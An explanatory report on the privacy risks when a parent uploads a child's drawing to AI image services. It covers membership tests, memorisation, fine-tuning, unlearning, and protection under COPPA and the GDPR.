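Suppose Maya's father thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trained on her drawing. Even at the best of these detection rates, a positive result would raise that to only about 29%, so he still couldn't reasonably accuse the company. A negative result would barely change his estimate, because the test misses most training images.

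The same test did much better on groups of pictures. With groups of 30, it ranked those from the training data above others more than 95% of the time. Qi and colleagues tried it on DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, where it outperformed an earlier method. But OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, so the researchers had to assume that pictures from a LAION list had been used. All three models are older than those the companies now offer.

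It is easier to tell which images were used to train an autoregressive model than a diffusion model. Kowalczuk and colleagues' test identified 94.57% of an autoregressive model's training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images, compared with 6.38% for similar tests on diffusion models. They could detect that a dataset had been used from as few as four of its images, while diffusion models required at least 200. However, their method relies on the model's internal predictions, which a parent using a commercial app can't normally see.

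Testing whether a group of pictures was used in training also requires similar pictures that the company definitely didn't use. Maya's father could compare 30 drawings he uploaded when she was seven with 30 he kept at home when she was nine, but her drawing would have changed so much that the test might detect the difference in her age instead of the training. A teacher who had uploaded half the drawings from one large art project could make a fairer comparison with the other half.

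### From one drawing to many

If Maya's father uploads one ordinary crayon drawing once, the risk that a large image generator will reproduce it is probably very small. The company may not train on it. If it does, the drawing will be one of many millions of pictures, and much of it will resemble other children's work.

One drawing can become several training examples. Maya's father might attach her picture to three separate requests to get three different stories. A local newspaper might publish it after a competition, and other sites might repost it with the same caption. Each copy increases the risk that a model will reproduce the picture, especially if the caption includes Maya's name, because a stranger could then type the name as a prompt.

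Text written on a drawing may create a separate risk. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to identify people in images, each of which had a "favorite number" added. During training, the model began to memorise the numbers, although it didn't need them for the task. A model that learns to describe drawings might memorise the name of a child's school in the same way. But the researchers detected the memorised numbers by comparing the model's errors when they showed it correct and incorrect numbers. That is weaker evidence than getting the model to reveal a number to someone who doesn't know it.

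Fine-tuning creates a much greater risk than a single upload. It means training an existing model further on a small collection, such as 20 of Maya's drawings, so that it can produce new pictures in her style. The model processes the same few drawings repeatedly, often with the same caption, which makes it more likely to memorise them. An ordinary storybook request doesn't involve fine-tuning.

Yarkoni and colleagues demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on three photographs of a coffee mug with simple patterns pasted onto it. The model reproduced the scenes exactly. When they repeated the experiment with more realistic product pictures, the model no longer made exact copies but still blended and altered scenes from the training images.

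*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) examines an attack on fine-tuned models shared online. The attacker downloads the fine-tuned model and the original model, then uses both to try to recover the small set of training pictures. A parent who fine-tunes a model on a child's drawings should therefore be about as careful about sharing the model as about sharing the drawings. Keeping the model on a home computer avoids this particular risk.

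No published study appears to have tried to extract children's drawings from an image generator, or measured how the risk grows with the number of drawings by one child. Researchers could start with a video model trained on animations of 174 drawings, some from Meta's public dataset. The collection is small, and they could compare the model's output with the public drawings. Meta's own software for finding a figure and its joints would be less useful to test because it produces boxes and points instead of pictures.

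### Imitating a style

An image generator can draw like a seven-year-old without reproducing any particular child's picture. It may have learned, from thousands of drawings, that young children draw people with large heads and stick arms. These features are so common that a new picture with them reveals almost nothing about any one child whose drawings were used in training.

A closer imitation doesn't require training on her work either. Her father, or a relative who has saved a copy, can attach one drawing and ask for a dog in the same style.

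Tests for extraction deliberately exclude this kind of resemblance. Nasr and colleagues, for example, did not count a new, clearly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama as memorised, because it was not a near-copy of any one photograph. American copyright law similarly protects a particular image but not the ideas in it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains. A company could therefore probably imitate Maya's general way of drawing people without infringing her copyright.

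Some cases fall between the two. Yarkoni and colleagues found a generated picture that combined a tattoo from one real photograph with hair from another. A model fine-tuned on Maya's drawings might similarly put the odd striped hat she always gives her grandmother into an otherwise new scene. Her family might recognise the hat at once, but software that compares whole pictures could miss it.

### Removing a picture from a model

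Deleting a drawing from a company's storage prevents later training on that copy, but doesn't change a model the company has already trained. The drawing's effect is spread across many of the model's internal numbers, which training on other pictures also changed, so there is no separate entry to erase. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy the whole model. Less drastic options are to retrain the model without the drawing, use machine unlearning or add an output filter. The table compares these three options with deleting the file alone.

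| Action | What changes | Does the drawing still affect the model? | Can users still get a similar picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored file | The company's storage | Yes, if training has already happened | Yes |
| Retrain without the drawing | The whole model | No | Possibly, based on other drawings |
| Use machine unlearning | Some or all of the model's internal numbers | Possibly | Less likely, but the picture may return |
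| Add an output filter | Software around the model | Yes | Only if the filter misses it |

Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a drawing's influence, but Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. A company is unlikely to spend that for one family. It could instead leave the drawing out of its next model if it can still find every copy, which would be difficult with the reviewed chats that Google has disconnected from users' accounts.

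Developers can also divide the training in advance so that they have to redo only part of it when someone requests a deletion. Bogen and colleagues note that developers can't do this for a model they have already trained in the usual way.

Even a fully retrained model may still produce similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers excluded copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still generate him because its training data included personal photographs in which he appeared. A model retrained without Maya's family portrait could likewise produce a crayon family much like hers.

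Machine unlearning, a cheaper approach, tries to remove a picture's influence by adjusting the existing model. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) states that removing one picture while keeping the ability to make similar ones is harder than removing a whole category. For example, a company could more easily stop a model from drawing in crayon at all than remove only what it learned from Maya.

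A picture can also return after a company has apparently removed it from a model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, tested six removal methods on a model trained on celebrity faces. They removed 300 pictures one after another, checking each time whether the model could still closely recover that picture, and checked all 300 again at the end. Depending on the method, between 3% and 54% of the pictures that had seemed removed had come back, although nobody had shown them to the model again. Later removals had changed the same internal numbers and partly undone the earlier ones.

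The researchers' own method, which had the 3% rate, took about 16 minutes of computing per picture on a fairly small model. The method with the 54% rate also made the model's other pictures much worse. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closer to a commercial generator, the team removed only 30 memorised pictures, and between 6% and 31% of successful removals later failed. A company with millions of users could receive far more than 30 requests, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

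Kim and colleagues could measure success because they chose pictures that the models could recover. Maya's drawing probably couldn't be recovered. If a company said it had unlearned the drawing, her father couldn't check by trying to extract it, because he would probably have failed before the unlearning too. A membership test on one picture would be too unreliable to confirm or refute the company's claim.

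An output filter checks each new picture before the user receives it, without changing the model. Other methods intervene earlier. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) presents one that steers the generator away from a memorised image while it is making the picture.

These methods work less well on partial copies. Yarkoni and colleagues tried an existing detector on their copied product scenes, and it was right only 59.5% of the time. With a related method for preventing copies, the number of product phrases that produced a copy fell from 28 to 22, and in some cases the generator no longer produced the requested item.

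A filter also has to recognise what it is meant to block. To stop a generator from reproducing Maya's family portrait, the company would need to keep the portrait, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, after her father had asked for it to be deleted.

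## When COPPA protects a child's drawing in the United States

COPPA gives American parents a legal right to make a company delete personal information it collected from their young child. Maya's father probably can't use that right for the drawing he uploaded to an AI assistant, because COPPA applies only if three conditions hold:

- the company collected the information online from a child under 13;
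- the service is child-directed, or the company actually knows that the user is under 13; and
- the upload contains "personal information".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA and sets out the details in its COPPA Rule. The FTC (2025) published amendments to the Rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. FTC staff also answer common questions in *Complying with COPPA: Frequently Asked Questions*, which doesn't bind the Commission. The January 2025 edition predates the amendments, so its definition of personal information is incomplete, but the amendments didn't change the provisions that its answers about pictures are based on.

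### Whether the information came from a child

According to the FAQ, COPPA does not cover information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults, including photographs of children that parents, grandparents, teachers or coaches upload to a general-audience site. COPPA therefore doesn't apply when Maya's father sends a general-purpose assistant her full name, her age and a picture of her face. If Maya sends the drawing herself, COPPA can protect even what she reveals about other people, such as the grandmother she drew in a hospital bed.

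A service aimed mainly at children has to assume that everyone who uploads a picture is a child. If Maya's father uses a cartoon-making app for young children, the company must treat his upload as if Maya had made it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that FTC staff added two exceptions in an earlier revision of the FAQ. One is for uploads to a part of the service meant for adults, such as a parents' corner. The other is for "mixed audience" services, which target children but not as their main audience. These may ask users their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13.

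### Child-directed services and actual knowledge

To decide whether a service is child-directed, the FTC considers its subject matter, animated characters, activities, advertising and actual audience. The 2025 amendments added examples of relevant evidence, including marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether Google's Storybook is child-directed. It makes picture books, and a service can be child-directed even if its terms exclude children, as Storybook's over-18 limit does. But Google advertises it to parents, and adults do the uploading, even though the finished books are for children. The FTC doesn't treat a service as child-directed merely because its content suits children. Even if the FTC decided that Storybook had a mixed audience, Google could rely on its users' stated ages, and the father's upload would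 still fall outside COPPA.

COPPA doesn't require a general-audience company to investigate its users' ages. The company becomes responsible once it actually knows that a particular user is under 13, for instance because a parent has reported it. The prompt "This is my kid's drawing. He's 7 years old" doesn't give the company that knowledge, because it gives the artist's age but implies that the user is an adult.

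It is less clear whether COPPA applies if a child types "I'm seven and I drew this" into a chat assistant. An FTC staff FAQ addresses a similar case, in which a child announces her age in an online forum. The company may lack actual knowledge if nobody there is aware of the post, but may have it if the company monitors posts or a responsible employee sees this one. The FAQ doesn't explain whether a company gains actual knowledge when its software reads the message or estimates the user's age from it. A human reviewer who saw the chat would learn the child's age, but couldn't tell whose account it came from if the company had already unlinked the two.

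The FTC has since made it easier for companies to check ages. Mondaq's *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* describes a policy of not acting against companies that collect personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age, if they meet detailed conditions. With more age checks, companies would more often have actual knowledge that a user is a child, but a check on the father's account would still show an adult.

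### Whether a drawing is personal information

The Rule's list of personal information includes a photograph, video or audio file that contains a child's image or voice. The list doesn't mention drawings, and a photo of a crayon drawing doesn't normally contain a child's image in the sense of showing what a real child looks like.

The closest comparison to a child's drawing in the amendments is an avatar, the cartoon figure that represents a user in a game. The FTC considered whether an avatar made from a child's photograph should count as personal information even if the company never receives the photograph. State attorneys general wanted to include such avatars, partly because someone might reconstruct the child's features from them. The FTC declined because it lacked evidence that avatars identify individuals and because companies would struggle to tell which avatars came from a real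 child's photograph. A seven-year-old's crayon self-portrait looks less like her than most avatars made from photographs would, so it is even less likely to count as personal information by itself.

COPPA can also protect a drawing because of other information in the upload. Its list of personal information includes Maya's first and last names together, and GPS coordinates in the photo file. Her first name and the name of her school are not on the list, although a neighbour might be able to identify her from them. However, the list also covers any information about a child or her parents that a company collects from the child and combines with a listed identifier, such as an email address or a device number that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different services. If Maya uploads a family portrait from her own account, the portrait and everything written on it will probably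 count as personal information.

The subject of the drawing may matter too. A picture of a dragon reveals little about the child who drew it, so a company could argue that it isn't information "concerning the child" even when it is linked to her device. That argument is weaker for a portrait of her family.

Handprint art, which is common in nurseries, may count as personal information even without the child's name. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, meaning bodily features that software can use to recognise someone, and the FTC's examples include handprints. A turkey made from a child's painted palm is a handprint, although a smeared one might be useless for recognition. The FTC mainly wanted to cover cases where software converts an image of a face or fingerprint into a template for matching. But it rejected requests to cover only identifiers that a company uses to recognise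 people, so a clear print could count even if the company never analysed it.

The FTC also concluded that COPPA can't cover inferences about children based on information that came from someone other than a child. If an assistant wrongly tells Maya's father that her drawing shows low self-esteem, COPPA gives him no right to have that guess deleted.

### What the FTC's examples mean for drawings

The FAQ's closest example is a children's painting app that keeps the paintings on the device but has buttons for sharing them by email or social media. Staff advise that the app needs verifiable parental consent because it enables a child to make personal information public. In the example, the child can add a message to the painting, and her email or social media account may identify her, so the advice doesn't establish that a painting alone is personal information.

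In another example, children upload photos of their pets or favourite places to an app. The company doesn't need to ask for consent if it removes any images of children, location data and other personal information before posting the photos, and uses persistent identifiers only to run the service, not to build profiles or target advertising.

A company could treat drawings similarly by removing names and location data and not linking the pictures to individual children. COPPA would then probably not restrict the company's use of the pictures, including for training a model. But the company would have to remove identifying details reliably, and Meta's reviewers found such details in about 7% of the drawings they checked, even after software had filtered the collection.

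Staff also explain that an app isn't collecting a photo if it only edits the photo on the child's device and never transmits it. An animation app that did all its work on a tablet could stay outside COPPA, but most AI services that parents use for drawings upload the drawings to the company's servers.

### Applying the conditions to families and classrooms

The table assumes that the upload contains personal information, which is likely if the user is logged in.

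| Who uploads, and where | Does the information come from a child? | Is the service child-directed, or does it know? | Does COPPA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's father, to a general AI assistant | No | No | No |
| Maya's father, to an app aimed mainly at children | The company must assume so | Child-directed | Yes |
| Maya, from a supervised account | Yes | The company knows her age | Yes |
| A ten-year-old, to a general assistant through his father's login | Yes | Usually neither | Usually not |
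| Pupils, to a primary-school art app | Yes | Usually child-directed | Yes, but the school may be able to consent |
| A teacher, to a general assistant | No | No | No |

The ten-year-old using his father's login is the kind of user COPPA should protect. If his father tells the company that a child is using the account, COPPA requires the company to get verifiable parental consent or delete the child's information.

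In a classroom, COPPA's protection depends on who uploads the drawing. If pupils upload their own drawings to an app, the school can consent on their parents' behalf, but only to uses that benefit the school and serve no other commercial purpose. The school probably could not consent to a company training its general image model on the drawings, so the company would need the parents' consent. FTC staff recommend that the school or district, rather than an individual teacher, make the decision and consider telling parents which services it has approved.

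If the teacher photographs all 25 drawings and uploads them herself, the information comes from an adult, so COPPA usually doesn't apply. The FTC proposed writing its approach to schools into the Rule but left it out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning to change the main federal law on school records.

### Verifiable parental consent

Before collecting personal information from a child, a company that COPPA covers must tell a parent what it will collect, how it will use it and who else will receive it. The company must then get the parent's consent by a method reasonably likely to confirm that the person consenting is the parent. It can use a signed form, a payment card, a call with trained staff, a check of official identification or questions that a child couldn't answer.

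Companies that keep children's information to themselves can use simpler methods to get a parent's consent. They can ask by email and then confirm the consent, for example with a second email. The 2025 amendments allow a similar process by text message and also let companies verify a parent through a card transaction without charging money. One industry programme had told the FTC that when parents were offered the card method and knew they would get a refund, they used it up to 11% of the time.

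These methods are better at confirming that someone is an adult than at confirming that the adult is the child's parent. In the FAQ, a company worries that the person using a credit card might be another adult. Staff reply that a company that gives proper notice and uses the card method correctly has met its obligation and needn't investigate further. Maya's grandmother could therefore pass the check with her own card, although she has no authority to consent for Maya.

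A parent can later review the child's information, have it deleted or refuse further use, though the company may then close the child's account. The company must ask for the parent's consent again before it materially changes how it uses the information. If it collected drawings only to make storybooks and later wanted to train an AI model on them, it would probably need new consent.

### AI training under the amended Rule

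Companies now need separate consent before giving a child's personal information to a third party, unless doing so is integral to the service. The FTC states that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. This statement is in the discussion of third-party sharing that the FTC published with the Rule, not in the Rule itself.

Suppose a children's storybook app sends Maya's drawing to another company, whose model illustrates the story. The app has to share the drawing to make the storybook, so it doesn't need separate consent to share it. If the other company will also keep the drawing to train its models, the app must ask Maya's father separately for permission, and it can't refuse to make the storybook if he says no.

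The separate-consent rule doesn't apply if the storybook company trains its own model, because it isn't disclosing the drawing to anyone. The company still has to tell the parent how it intends to use the drawing and get consent, but it can ask by email for a single yes or no covering both the storybook and the training. COPPA also forbids companies to demand more information than an activity reasonably requires, but this wouldn't help the child much, since the training uses the same drawing as the storybook.

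The FTC had proposed a stricter retention rule that might have made such training harder. The rule would have let companies keep children's information only for the specific purposes for which they collected it, "and not for a secondary purpose". An advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count as a secondary purpose. The FTC replied that a company may collect children's information for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses those purposes. It then dropped the phrase as unnecessary and confusing. The FTC didn't address model training in its reply, but a company could argue that training improves the service.

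The final Rule forbids companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. A company must publish a policy stating why it needs the information and when it will delete it. The FTC refused to make exceptions for game scores or lifetime subscriptions, but allows a company to keep information for a set time after a child last uses the service.

The Rule sets no maximum retention period. *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, by the law firm McDermott, cites a complaint by Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner when the agency adopted the amendments, that the Rule does not define "indefinitely". A company could therefore choose a very long period and still technically comply. McDermott expects the FTC to propose further changes and thinks it could reconsider the ban on indefinite retention.

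### Fines and orders to destroy models

The retention ban requires companies to delete children's information but doesn't mention models trained on it. The FTC has dealt with some of those models through settlements.

| Case | What the government alleged | Law | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | FTC Act | Delete those photos and destroy face recognition models built from users' pictures; no fine |
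| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | COPPA | $1.5 million; delete the data and destroy algorithms derived from it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | A school platform used pupils' data for advertising and left parental consent to schools | COPPA and FTC Act | $6 million, suspended because it couldn't pay; delete data and models obtained without consent |
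| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and didn't fully honour deletion requests | COPPA and FTC Act | $25 million; delete certain recordings and stop using them to improve algorithms |
| Disney, 2025 | Disney mislabelled children's videos on YouTube, allowing data collection for targeted advertising | COPPA | $10 million and a programme to check its labels |
| TikTok, 2026 | Children under 13 could bypass a restricted mode | COPPA | $400 million, of which $100 million is conditional |

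The Everalbum case is the closest precedent for Maya's father. Users uploaded family photos to ordinary accounts, and the company used them to build face recognition software. The FTC relied on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it didn't matter who had uploaded the photos or whether they showed children.

In the Alexa case, the FTC alleged that children's recordings helped Amazon train Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Children's drawings could be similarly valuable to a company whose software has trouble recognising the tadpole-shaped people that young children draw. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that wanting to improve algorithms does not override a legal ban on keeping data indefinitely. But the settlement did not require Amazon to destroy the models it had already trained.

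None of these orders applied to a large general-purpose model. Destroying a whole model is easier to justify for a specialised tool than for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, where children's drawings might make up a tiny fraction of the training data. All six cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether COPPA authorises such an order.

Recent cases have focused more on money. The law firm Davis Polk links to September 2025 FTC announcements about Disney and a robot-toy maker. The toy maker had allegedly allowed children's data to be collected without parental consent. The Justice Department (2026) called the TikTok settlement one of the largest recoveries ever in a COPPA case. MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026) describes the charge that children aged 12 and under could avoid a "Kids Mode" that would have limited data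 collection.

The Justice Department announced no requirement for TikTok to delete data or models. TikTok will pay the last $100 million only when a court cancels an earlier order against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The government would then collect more money but give up an existing way to supervise the company. The department argued that TikTok had already changed its ownership and improved its protections for young users.

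The FTC does not appear to have announced a COPPA settlement with an AI storybook or image service by early December 2026, though its investigations are usually confidential. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the parent companies of Google and Facebook, to provide information for a study of chatbots that act as companions to young people. It did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

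Parents can't sue under COPPA. They can complain to the FTC, which doesn't resolve individual disputes, or to their state's attorney general, who can also enforce the law. In January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation.

### Other protection for uploads by adults

The FTC Act can help when a company breaks a promise. If a company promised not to train on temporary chats but trained on Maya's drawing from one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. The Act is much less useful if the company openly reserves the right to train. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits. The company could argue that Maya's father could have avoided any injury by turning training off in the settings.

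State privacy laws give some families a right to deletion, but whether that right covers information an adult supplied about a child depends on the law's wording. California's law lets people have a business delete information about themselves that it collected from them. It isn't clear that this covers facts about Maya that her father supplied. Virginia's law covers personal data "provided by or obtained about" a person, and a parent can make the request for a child under 13. Maya's family would have a stronger claim in Virginia to have a drawing her father uploaded deleted, if the upload identifies her.

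An unusually strong biometric law in Illinois lets people sue companies that collect scans of their face or hand geometry without written permission. The law excludes photographs, writing samples and signatures from its definition of biometric identifiers, so it wouldn't protect a child's drawing or the name she wrote on it. It could apply if an AI service scanned the face of a child holding up her drawing.

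### Schools

The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) can apply to a teacher's upload that COPPA doesn't cover. It limits how schools that receive federal education funding disclose identifiable information from pupils' records. It protects records directly related to a pupil that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A drawing kept in an assessment folder may qualify, but one sent home the same afternoon probably doesn't. Parents can't sue under FERPA, but they can complain to the Department of Education.

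Another federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, requires school districts to notify parents of activities that collect pupils' information for marketing or sale, and to let them opt their children out. California restricts the use of pupils' information for targeted advertising or profiling, but only by services designed and marketed for schools, so its law probably wouldn't cover a teacher's personal account with a general AI assistant. Oklahoma, Idaho and Arizona require schools to put privacy protections in their contracts with suppliers or to prohibit secondary uses without parental consent. Those contracts wouldn't cover such an account either.

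### Teenagers and Congress

COPPA stops protecting children on their 13th birthday. The FTC Act and many state privacy laws still apply to a 14-year-old who uploads her sketchbook to ChatGPT, and in California a business that knows her age generally needs her permission to sell her personal information. A company that trains its own model on her sketches isn't normally selling them, so to prevent that use she would have to find the training setting and turn it off.

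Congress has considered a proposal, known as COPPA 2.0, to extend COPPA to teenagers. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package included data privacy protections for children and teenagers (Law360, *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*), but key senators thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable.

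On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the House and Senate still had to settle their differences. The committee approved four proposals in all, aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

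Raising COPPA's age limit would help the 14-year-old with the sketchbook, at least on services that know her age. Maya is already under the limit, so COPPA would help her only if Congress also extended it to information that adults supply about children.

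## What the GDPR requires in Europe

If Maya's family lived in Dublin, the GDPR could protect her drawing even though her father uploaded it from his own account. Unlike COPPA, the GDPR covers a child's personal data even when an adult uploads it. The company could still make the storybook, and perhaps train on the drawing, but it would need a legal basis for each use.

### Whether a drawing is personal data

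Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. No European court appears to have decided whether a child's drawing qualifies, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has considered whether an exam script does. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld the script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed with the institute.

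The CJEU ruled that Nowak's exam script was personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, and Nowak's answers met all three tests. They reflected what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. His handwriting and the examiner's comments were also information about him.

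Maya's family portrait is probably personal data because of its content alone, since it shows who belongs to her family and how well she draws and writes. An AI assistant's remarks about the portrait resemble the examiner's comments. If the assistant tells her father that she drew herself small because of low self-esteem, that guess is probably her personal data too, even if it is wrong.

As under COPPA, a drawing of a dragon is a harder case. A later CJEU ruling, EDPS v SRB (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025), concerned comments that an EU agency had collected from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The court held that personal opinions are necessarily linked to their author, whatever their content, purpose or effect, because they express the author's thinking. A lawyer could argue that a drawing of a dragon also expresses a child's thinking, but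 a court might not extend the ruling from opinions to drawings.

The agency had passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the commenters' names. The court accepted that such data can be personal for the organisation that can identify the commenters but not for a recipient that can't. The agency still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

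While the drawing is in the father's account, Google can connect it with his family. Once Google removes that connection, a drawing of an unsigned dragon may no longer identify anyone, and so may fall outside the GDPR, but a portrait with Maya's name and school on it still identifies her. Many of the drawings in Meta's public dataset may also fall outside the GDPR for a stranger who downloads them.

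### Why the parent's role doesn't exempt the company

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. Maya's father can therefore photograph her drawing, upload it and send the finished book to her grandmother without having to comply with the GDPR. The exemption doesn't cover the company. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to businesses that provide the means for household activities.

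Parents and relatives can lose the exemption by publishing material to an unlimited audience. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove photos of her grandchildren that she had posted on Facebook and Pinterest without their mother's permission. The court could not establish that only a limited group could see them. Publicly posting a drawing that shows Maya's full name and school could raise the same problem, but sending a storybook privately to relatives ordinarily wouldn't.

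### The legal ground for making the storybook

A company can use someone's personal data if it needs the data to perform a contract with that person. Maya's father has a contract with Google, so this ground can cover his account details and his request. It doesn't cover information about Maya, who is not a party to the contract.

Google makes a similar distinction in its European terms for Gemini. Its legal basis for answering users' requests is the contract with them, but it relies on legitimate interests to process personal data that users supply about other people. Its example is summarising an email from a named contact. A parent who names their daughter and asks for a story based on her drawing seems to be making the same kind of request.

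Google could easily justify this use. The father has asked for the book, Maya may enjoy it, and Google needs the drawing to make it.

### The legal ground for training

Google also relies on legitimate interests to improve its services and develop machine learning technologies, including by training new models. But it asks for consent before using audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video feature, to improve its services. If Maya's father shows her drawing to the camera during a Live session, Google needs his permission to use the recording this way, but if he uploads a photo of the drawing, Google can train on it by default while Keep Activity is on.

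To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass a three-part test:

1. It must have a lawful and specific interest.
2. It must need the data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the person concerned must not override the company's interest.

Google would probably pass the first part of the legitimate interests test for Maya's drawing. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association, the CJEU confirmed that a purely commercial interest can count as legitimate. The aim of building an image model that can interpret children's drawings is lawful and reasonably specific, although "improving our services" alone would be vague.

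Necessity is harder to show, because the company must consider whether it could get a similar result with less personal data. It might use drawings from families who volunteered them, or crop out names before training. In Meta's experiments with its animation demo, a small, carefully labelled set of drawings did almost as well as a huge one, which weakens the case for collecting every available drawing to train a specialised tool. A company developing a general image model could argue that it needs a much wider variety of pictures.

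In the third part, the company weighs its interest against the likely effects on Maya, what she could reasonably expect, and any safeguards. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR requires particular care "where the data subject is a child". This makes training on children's data harder for the company to justify, but doesn't prohibit it. The requirement applies no matter whose account the drawing comes from.

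Training a model on an unsigned drawing of a dragon would probably be allowed under the GDPR because the likely harm is tiny, especially if the company removes the account details and lets the family opt out. Using a portrait with Maya's full name and school on it, accompanied by her father's worries about her behaviour, is much harder to justify. Her father may know about the training setting, but a seven-year-old wouldn't expect her picture to help build a commercial model.

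In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU doubted that improving a product could justify Meta's extensive combination of data about its users, especially if the user was a child. Training on one drawing is much less intrusive than tracking someone across many websites, so the ruling doesn't settle whether improving a product can justify such training. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads EU supervision of Google and Meta, took a stricter position in 2021 guidance, advising companies that their legitimate interests should not interfere with a child's best interests at any level.

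A company needs more than legitimate interests to process health information. If Maya's father types that a doctor has diagnosed her with autism, or her drawing identifies her grandmother as a hospital patient, the company also needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data, such as explicit consent.

### When the GDPR requires parental consent

Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's consent only when a company offers an online service directly to a child, relies on consent to use the child's data, and the child is too young to consent alone. Children can consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which can't be below 13. The age is 16 in Ireland and Germany and 15 in France.

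Article 8 doesn't apply when Maya's father uploads her drawing to Storybook, because Google offers the feature to adults and doesn't rely on consent to train on uploaded pictures. Article 8 would apply if a children's drawing app in Dublin asked Maya to consent to training on her drawings. The app would then need her father's consent and have to make reasonable efforts to check that he had parental responsibility for her.

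Children keep their other GDPR protections after they reach the age in Article 8. Regulators generally treat everyone under 18 as a child, so a company that wants to train on a 16-year-old's sketchbook still has to give her age extra weight in the balancing test.

### Limits on secondary use

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify its purposes when it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Google's privacy notice lists both answering requests and training models, so training isn't a new purpose, but it still needs its own legal ground. If a company collected drawings only to make storybooks and later wanted to publish them in a dataset, it would have to consider how closely the purposes were related and how publication might affect the children. The GDPR allows further use for scientific research more readily, but requires safeguards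 such as removing names where possible.

Data minimisation means using only the personal data needed for each purpose. A storybook company may need Maya's first name for the story, but training a model on how children draw arms doesn't require the name of her school. The company would also have to justify any long retention period, such as the three years Google keeps reviewed chats.

Companies must also explain what they do with personal data. When data comes from someone else, as Maya's does, the company normally has to inform the person concerned within a month. If this would be impossible or require disproportionate effort, the company is exempt but must take other steps, such as publishing the information. A company with no contact details for Maya would probably rely on that exception. The GDPR doesn't require it to collect more information about her just to send her a notice.

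A service that addresses children must explain how it uses their data in language they can understand. A drawing app for seven-year-olds might say, "We keep your picture and use it to teach our computer to draw." Children wouldn't learn this from a vague promise to make the app better.

### Objecting and asking for erasure

Maya has the right to object to any use of her data that relies on legitimate interests, and her father can normally do this for her. He may have to explain why the use is a problem in her particular situation, for example because the drawing shows a family illness. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests.

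Google accepts objections through its Help Center and through a "Report legal issue" option below Gemini's answers. Users can also ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in an answer. Maya's father could use this to challenge the guess about her self-esteem. In the Nowak case, the CJEU said that the right to correct data doesn't allow a candidate to replace wrong exam answers afterwards. Similarly, Maya can't demand that a company correct the extra child in her drawing, but she may be able to correct a company's record that treats the child as her sister.

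Maya's father can ask a company to erase the drawing if, for example, the company no longer needs it, the objection succeeds, or the company used it unlawfully. Maya can still ask for this as an adult. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims.

The reviewed chats that Google disconnects from accounts are a difficult case. Under the GDPR, a company that can't identify someone in its records may refuse that person's request, but must reconsider if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Maya's father could send the original picture and the upload date, which might help Google find a matching image. Courts don't appear to have decided whether Google would have to search for one.

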